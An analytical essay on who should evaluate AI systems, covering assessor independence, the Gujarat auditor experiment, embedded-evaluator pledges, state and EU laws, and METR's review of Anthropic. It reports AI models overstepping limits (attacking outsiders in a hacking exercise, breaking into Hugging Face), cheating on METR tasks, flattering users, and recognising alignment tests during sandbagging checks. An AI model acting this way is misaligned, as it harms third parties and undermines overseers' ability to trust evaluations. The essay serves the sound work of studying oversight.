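People in the industry disagree about who should evaluate AI systems, and most of them have something to gain from the answer. In *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, Wang argues for keeping evaluation in-house. He writes that "evaluation is the product", and that companies cannot outsource their product. Wang is co-founder and chief operating officer of Kaon AI, which would benefit if customers accepted private evals.

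Wang argues that an AI product is good if users find it valuable enough to return to, and that the relevant evidence is inside the product. An outside test can score a single answer, but it can't show that a user left two weeks later because the assistant had forgotten a preference. Standards of quality also differ between a coding assistant and a tutor. He expects companies to bypass general evaluation platforms and build their own systems around their users' behaviour.

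This is persuasive as advice on improving a product. Descript and Dropbox both built their evals from what they knew about their users. But it gives no one outside Kaon AI a reason to believe Kaon AI's results. Wang's preferred evidence can also mislead the company itself. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well on this kind of measure because users came back to it more often.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) write in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that the companies building AI systems "cannot credibly evaluate their own products", just as companies can't audit their own accounts and drug makers can't approve their own drugs. They praise some developers' self-evaluations as sophisticated and transparent, but object that these developers are still evaluating their own products. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, which builds independent evaluations and would gain customers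 if this view prevailed.

Freedman and Hadfield agree. Freedman runs an organisation called Fathom, and Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Both support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license outside organisations to check whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits.

Some developers accept much of the criticism. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, and is giving outside evaluators deep access to the evidence it can't publish. Outside evaluation is also in Anthropic's interest, because a favourable judgment from METR would persuade more people than another from Anthropic.

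Goldfarb and colleagues go too far if they mean that nobody should believe anything a developer reports about itself. Readers have good reason to believe Anthropic's account of the break-ins, and they can check a GPQA score. Their argument is much stronger when applied to a statement like "our model is safe", which depends on many private choices that all benefit the company.

Forum AI's own evaluations also require some trust, because it keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't optimise for them. It does publish its standards and explain how it validates its graders. It also proposes that private bodies certify AI systems, and suggests that certificates would help responsible companies stand out. If those companies paid for the certificates, the certifier would have a reason to keep them happy, as an auditor does when paid by the company it audits.

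## What makes an outside assessor independent?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The auditor is usually an outside private firm, which the factory chooses and pays. In 2009, four economists worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half the eligible factories in two industrial regions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares what auditors reported under the old and new arrangements.

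### An experiment with pollution auditors

Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that audit reports under the old system were unreliable, even though its rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably reporting pollution levels they had never measured.

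The researchers randomly picked 233 of the study's 473 plants to move to a new system. They also randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, which the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

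Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors didn't know anyone might check.

| Readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings that falsely showed a plant within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings for airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

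These figures compare two groups of plants in the same season, not the same plants before and after the change. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, which could explain some of this gap without any dishonesty by the auditors. But plants under the new system also knew the date, and false reports were far rarer there. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them, so the difference can't be explained only by the new system attracting more honest firms. Plants under the new system also ended up polluting less, especially the dirtiest ones.

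Gujarat's auditors were separate companies with formal qualifications, but under the old system their reports were probably little more reliable than the plants' own would have been. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a generous fixed fee can still take a bribe if nobody rechecks its readings, and rechecks do little if auditors need a reputation for leniency to get hired again.

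### What to ask about an AI assessor

Because AI developers usually choose their own outside evaluators, most evaluators are in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system.

A developer that chooses its own assessor can get a lenient verdict even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a model is not quite safe enough, and each of five honest assessors has an independent 30% chance of approving it (the figures are invented). The chance that at least one would approve it is 83% (1 − 0.7^5). A developer wouldn't normally commission all five and discard the bad reports, but it can learn from their past work which ones tend to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

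A fee that depends on a good result creates a conflict of interest, and even a fixed fee can influence an assessor who hopes for another contract. The fee also has to cover the cost of doing the work properly, which it often didn't in Gujarat. AI evaluators can also run short of time, and Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints of "razor-thin" deadlines.

The developer may also buy other services from the assessor. If an assessor earns $2 million from evaluating a model and $50 million from advising the same company, it has much more to lose than the evaluation fee. In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, so that an assessor can't report a fault and then sell the developer the repair.

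Finally, the assessor's staff may have their own conflicts of interest. AEF-1, a standard for outside AI evaluations, says people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. Someone who hopes to work for the company has a similar conflict, but it is harder to police because there is nothing to declare.

### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 18 September, the group behind AEF-1 published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets out five conditions:

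1. **Independence.** AI companies must not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment or reward depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest.
2. **Different viewpoints.** A company should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
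3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and the company may redact only for limited reasons.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies must not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding they can count on even then.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

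Under the letter's conditions, developers could still choose and pay their evaluators, so a developer could meet the first condition and still hire only organisations it expects to be lenient. The fourth condition partly addresses this, since an evaluator with guaranteed funding can worry less about its next contract, but the letter leaves open who would provide the money.

Several signatories run evaluation organisations, which would gain work if every developer followed the letter's advice. But the conditions would also restrict what those organisations could sell, so the advice only partly serves their commercial interests.

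### METR, Accenture and government institutes

METR gave good evidence of its independence when it publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, even though Anthropic could stop inviting METR to review its work. An evaluator that will disagree publicly despite that risk is more credible than one that only has a good conflict-of-interest policy.

METR does less well on selection, because it needs a developer's agreement to see confidential material. Its nonprofit status doesn't guarantee financial independence, since a nonprofit can depend on donors who have invested in AI companies or on free computing power from the companies themselves. METR's funding therefore deserves as much scrutiny as a commercial firm's fees. METR also contributed to the conditions used to judge it here, as Charles Foster of its policy staff signed the letter and co-wrote AEF-1.

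On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a large consulting firm. Kalkar and colleagues describe the partnership as the start of a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture's size is an advantage in one respect, because it could lose the evaluation contract without much harm to the company, while a small evaluator might have to lay off staff.

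But consulting firms often also earn money by helping clients adopt AI models. If Accenture does significant business of this kind with Anthropic, the arrangement fails the letter's first condition, however careful the individual evaluators are. Separate teams and bonuses would reduce the conflict, but the firm's leaders would still know which relationship brought in more money. Anthropic also initiated the partnership, so it could influence the practice's working methods from the start.

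Government institutes avoid most of these commercial conflicts but have political ones. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, and no developer owns them. A government may still want its country's AI companies to succeed, or may buy from them, and ministers can cut an institute's budget.

The UK institute also cannot choose freely what to test, because it needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. After the July incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic kept a newer model out of the institute's pre-release testing. The institute lacked independence when it investigated the attacks in that incident, because its own test design had helped make them possible, and an inquiry by someone else would have been easier to trust.

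### Paying into a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers keep paying for assessments but no longer choose the assessors. Their plan relies on independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies licensed or designated to check AI systems against stated criteria.

The law would require companies to pay fees into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale. One public or nonprofit body would decide which organisations qualify as verifiers. A separately governed fund administrator would then invite qualified organisations to bid for each assessment by submitting a plan. The administrator would first check that each plan was technically sound, then compare prices only among those that passed. The company could object to a verifier by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't request one it preferred.

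Verifiers would be paid as they completed stages of the work, such as collecting the data and delivering the final report. They would earn no more for a favourable finding or for finding extra faults, since a bonus for faults might tempt them to exaggerate. Part of the fund would pay for repeat assessments that neither the companies nor the original verifier could block.

This closely resembles the new system in Gujarat, where plants also could not choose their auditors, and auditors were paid from a pool and had their work rechecked. Rechecking would be much harder in AI, however. An engineer can recheck a chimney by putting the same kind of instrument in it, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Two competent teams might well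 disagree about how dangerous a model is. Gujarat's accuracy bonus would then be risky, because it could reward verifiers for guessing what the second team would say.

The paper's precedents support only parts of the plan. American public companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, but the companies still hire the auditors. Drug companies pay fees toward the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, but the FDA is a government agency. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on Meta for more. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

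The plan also gives the fund administrator a lot of power. A developer that wanted a lenient verifier would have a strong reason to lobby the administrator, which would assign all verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues try to guard against this with fixed terms, published rules, yearly financial audits and a ban on companies or verifiers helping to govern the fund. These safeguards seem sensible, though most of the institutions in the plan don't exist yet. The researchers work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which might benefit from a compulsory fund.

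### Evaluators who think alike

Random assignment can't help much if all the qualified assessors think alike. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which Kalkar and colleagues quote, argues that many evaluators have close social and cultural ties to AI company staff. They often know the same people and belong to "similar schools of thought" about AI's risks, which could produce a "monoculture".

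Some overlap between assessors and developers is hard to avoid, because few people know how to test the most capable models and many of them learned by working at or with the companies that build them. Shared opinions also don't necessarily favour the developer, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows.

The bigger danger is probably that evaluators all look for the same problems. If most of them focus on bioweapons and hacking, a developer can hire three and still learn nothing about whether its chatbot flatters vulnerable users. Kalkar and colleagues make a similar criticism of US legislation, most of which concentrates on catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models. An AI tool that screens job applicants unfairly could harm many people without causing a catastrophe. Catastrophes may deserve priority because they can't be undone, but that doesn't justify ignoring other harms.

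The open letter's second condition would help if the organisations a developer brings in really have different views. Kalkar and colleagues also recommend mixed teams. For example, people with disabilities would help test whether an AI tool is accessible in the places where they would use it. The researchers accept that evaluators will have opinions, but ask them not to decide the result in advance. They admit this is hard to enforce. An evaluator who owns shares in a company can declare them and step aside, but no equivalent procedure exists for one who has spent ten years among people with the same beliefs.

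### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to define independence, mostly by restricting ownership and payment.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Are assessments compulsory? | What counts as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large developers | No financial interest in either direction; no pay that depends on results |
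| California SB 813 | Enacted; state must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 | No | No dependence on the assessed company or control by it; no pay that depends on results |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Would be, every six months | Verifiers would need a licence through the Commerce Department |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft for Congress | Would be, every six months | Verifiers would need a licence, primarily from CAISI |
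| EU code of practice | In use, but joining is voluntary | Yes for companies that sign, with two exceptions | Evaluators must be external and suitably qualified; the company appoints them |

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require them. The Illinois rule covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliated companies. The first audits are due in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

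Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires the auditor and may pay it. The auditor must be competent, and its report must list the people involved, explain how the auditor handles conflicts of interest and include the lead auditor's signature. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

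Gujarat's old rules were stricter than the Illinois law in some ways. They required auditors to be certified and limited how long one firm could audit the same plant, while the Illinois law does neither. The Illinois law also sets no penalty for auditors that are too lenient, and it doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a big consulting contract would disqualify a firm. AI auditors will probably care more about their reputations than Gujarat's did, since far more people will read their reports. But Illinois has adopted the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

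The audit is also narrower than its name suggests. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety section, which mainly requires it to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was weak. But the same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a determined auditor would have grounds to examine the evidence behind a developer's claims.

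California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. A state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for designating verification organisations, but developers don't have to use one. The agency must consider whether a verifier is free of the assessed company's control and doesn't depend on it for operations or management. The verifier may accept payment from that company "at reasonable market rates", but in Gujarat the market rate was too low to pay for an honest audit.

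A company may still want a voluntary audit because California courts can treat one as relevant evidence if somebody sues over harm from an AI system. The audit isn't conclusive evidence, so a good result wouldn't automatically protect the company.

Kalkar and colleagues list several other state measures. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five verification organisations, and Virginia has commissioned a study of whether such organisations would be useful. California will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence.

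Neither federal proposal had become law by October 2026. Both would add a licensing authority that could remove a verifier for being too close to the industry. Illinois has no such authority. The Great American AI Act would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This could prevent a developer from using a lawsuit to silence an honest verifier, but it would also prevent people harmed by a verifier's carelessness from suing it. The draft would also override some state AI laws. The Trump administration and leading developers have backed a voluntary accord, which Kalkar and colleagues regard as self-regulation.

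The EU's AI Act is binding, but the code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply, as Georgetown's CSET explains. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that the Commission would be able to enforce them one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

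Companies that sign the safety chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* agree to have independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to testing the models themselves. According to an encyclopedia entry of the same name, a company can skip outside testing if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the code, or if it can't find a suitably qualified evaluator.

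The first exception could prevent a lot of duplicated work on minor updates. But "similarly safe" depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, and two models with similar scores can behave very differently, as Mythos 5 and its successor did in the UK institute's simulated hacking exercises. The second exception is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but it may leave a company as the only judge of a risk that hardly anyone outside it knows how to test.

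## What can outside assessors see, and what may they publish?

An assessor with no conflicts of interest can still learn little if it has only a customer's access to the model. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, done before the model's release. METR tested the model through the API and drew on its earlier work with other models and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

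### 38 hard tasks

METR wanted a quick upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do, which requires tasks that the model fails. If a model can't finish a programming job that takes a person two days, it presumably can't run a research project for several weeks either, so the tester can rule out that more dangerous ability.

METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR couldn't establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities, and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to find one by testing alone.

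METR did see Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. It concluded that the model was "likely" unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evals and more information from the developer.

The model would have reached the ceiling of the 38 tasks even if an Anthropic employee had run them instead of METR, an independent assessor. But an employee could also have asked whether colleagues were already giving the model whole projects.

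The tasks also measured only what Mythos 5 could do. A month later, at the UK AI Security Institute, the model attacked real outsiders to complete a hacking exercise. Harder software tasks wouldn't have predicted that, because they don't measure what a model is willing to do.

### OpenAI's advice to testers

Outsiders can learn more from limited access by designing their tests well. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises them to state exactly which claim they are testing, because different claims need different setups. To find the most a model can do, testers should use the best harness and the largest budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare two models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack a realistic adversary could.

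The token budget can greatly affect a model's score. When the UK institute raised the limit on its simulated hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI says testers should report such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do. But showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires an upper bound, which is much harder to get because a better harness or a bigger budget might always raise the score.

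OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $100, a success costs $5,000 on average. Some attackers would consider that cheap, even though a 2% success rate sounds reassuring.

Testers should check for anything that could distort the score, such as cheating, refusals, leaked answers and broken tasks. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks of about 13 hours. After people reviewed the successes and METR discounted those that involved cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

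This is good advice, and most of it applies to internal evals too. But outsiders can't follow all of it without the developer's help. They may need to know which harness suits the model, and they need records of its reasoning to tell whether it was trying. OpenAI says it offers guidance on harnesses and provides reasoning records where testers need them. It also asks outsiders to test its models at least once with Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because many customers use Codex, but the ARC-AGI-3 dispute showed that a company's own harness can produce much higher scores.

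OpenAI explicitly left open how outsiders should test for misalignment. Two months later, its own models broke into Hugging Face.

### When the model suspects a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an eval. Apollo suggested to the model that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on another.

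Those scores suggest that the model wasn't sandbagging. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of comparison samples. The scores don't show whether GPT-5.5 answered honestly only because it suspected a test or would have done so anyway.

If Apollo had seen only the answers, it would have had nearly perfect scores and no reason to doubt them.

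The developer's own testers have the same problem, because a model can recognise an internal eval as easily as an external one. But they can also look through records of ordinary, unstaged work inside the company, which outsiders need permission to see.

### Dangers before release

Until recently, outsiders often received only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that the company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing this checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The break-in happened before the finished model could have been tested.

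Developers also use their own models long before the public can. A misaligned model could run without authorisation on the company's computers, or tamper with the training of its successor. Its success would depend partly on the company's precautions, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings. The same model could therefore be quite safe in one company and dangerous in another, and testing the model alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

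Testing the finished product makes more sense for the retailer with the refund agent, because the agent can't pay customers until the retailer installs it. Hugging Face had no chance to test anything first.

Apollo Research concludes that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo was working toward becoming an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it stood to benefit from that conclusion. But its point about timing holds regardless of who does the testing.

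### The September pledges

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported embedded evaluation in September 2026, and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter also links to supportive posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment, and calls it a first step toward controlling the pace of AI development.

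Apollo warned that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions. It proposed that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or refute them.

That would also help because access by itself isn't evidence. An evaluator could spend months in a company's offices, reading documents and talking to helpful people, and leave with little more than a good impression. If the evaluator starts from a claim such as "our monitors cover every internal use of this model", everyone knows in advance what would prove it wrong. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

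Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees office space, company equipment and the use of internal tools. It kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had by then been studying Anthropic for two months. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team also saw employee surveys.

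Only Anthropic could provide some of this material, such as the benchmark scores it gave METR for models it had never released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. The scores for the unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. Including the most recent of these models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

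Still, METR had less access than an employee. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. It worked from Anthropic's records and interviews. METR could therefore judge for itself what the scores meant, but it relied on Anthropic to have measured them correctly.

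METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled covers only well-specified tasks. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, a 1.9-fold speed-up means it now rises by 19 points a year.

| Estimate | Recent pace, relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
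| Index, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or assumptions about task difficulty. Changing the difficulty assumption produces estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The team was not unanimous. Slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

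METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that without AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

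The assessment also revealed details that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report in August. The public version said that the pace had not yet doubled, while the private version gave a central estimate of a speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

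Brinsa reports METR's view that describing the speed-up of 1.97 as "roughly two" would have told readers more than saying, accurately, that it was less than 2. That seems right, because someone who read only the public version could have supposed that the speed-up was 1.2.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the supporting evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability the company gets from the same computing power) and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see most of the analysis behind that conclusion.

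METR quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to redact "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, gave much the same reason, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

This reason is fair, and it is partly about safety. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing how to speed it up could harm everyone. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

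Misuse is a separate concern that affects both access and publication. People who test a model's hacking ability often need a version with weaker safeguards than customers get. Anyone who stole that version or ran it carelessly could do serious damage, so Anthropic asked its testing partners to take stricter precautions.

Because of redactions, readers have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't profit from a low estimate and the one it published was less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own public statement. But METR can make mistakes too, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

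METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. It disclosed, too, that Anthropic had partway through dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities research. Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the matter. Readers can't know whether the result would have embarrassed Anthropic, but without METR's disclosure they wouldn't know that a check had been planned.

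METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team might have read the same data differently, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the evidence. Redaction would matter less if the evidence were clear, because any competent assessor would then reach the same conclusion.

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, but readers can still test whether METR's conclusion is plausible. Because of the redaction, Cotra estimated how much AI would have to help researchers for overall progress to double.

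Suppose more computing power and better algorithms each supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate. Algorithms would then have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's figures.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If their work and experiments contribute equally and only the work gets faster, an overall improvement of 2 to 3 times requires the work to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times.

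In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weak evidence because her calculation depends on rough assumptions and the staff voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which fits its earlier doubts about whether people can judge how AI affects their own work.

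A better check would be to let more people read the full version. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Assessors can also judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria. Readers still didn't see the redacted passages, but they had an outside opinion on whether Anthropic had good reasons to remove them.

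### OpenAI's four agreements

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. None of them will examine the whole company.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, eval results and monitoring records |
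| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved copies of the model from that run, with its training, eval and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evals capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected evals, and transcripts from earlier training and testing |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Researchers working at OpenAI with Goodfire's own software |

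Transluce will assess the evals, not just the model, so its work is especially relevant to people who read system cards. If OpenAI's test for deception misses deception, a good score on it is little evidence that the model doesn't deceive.

Transluce probably also has the most restrictive published term. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. If that model tried something like the attack on Hugging Face, the public wouldn't learn of it from Transluce. OpenAI can also request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information from the report, and it must approve the staff who take part.

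Some other terms protect Transluce. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and it can publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is separate from the company's management but still part of OpenAI's structure.

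Apollo has somewhat different terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a month. Apollo can report the gap if the logs show it. Otherwise, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits the conclusions. This rule makes some sense, because an employee can be wrong. But embedded evaluators learn a lot from conversations that they would never find in documents, and the rule makes that information the hardest to publish.

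Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

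Mowshowitz is glad the agreements exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, and he considers all four organisations good choices. But he objects that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised on 12 September. Transluce also writes that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI says it is fulfilling a commitment under a voluntary accord with the White House, which may well be true, but that commitment is separate from Altman's promise. The pilots could still lead to access closer to what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

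On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot's work. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. Without that right, Apollo might have to report only that it had found no sign of subversion, and readers could easily assume it had been able to look everywhere.
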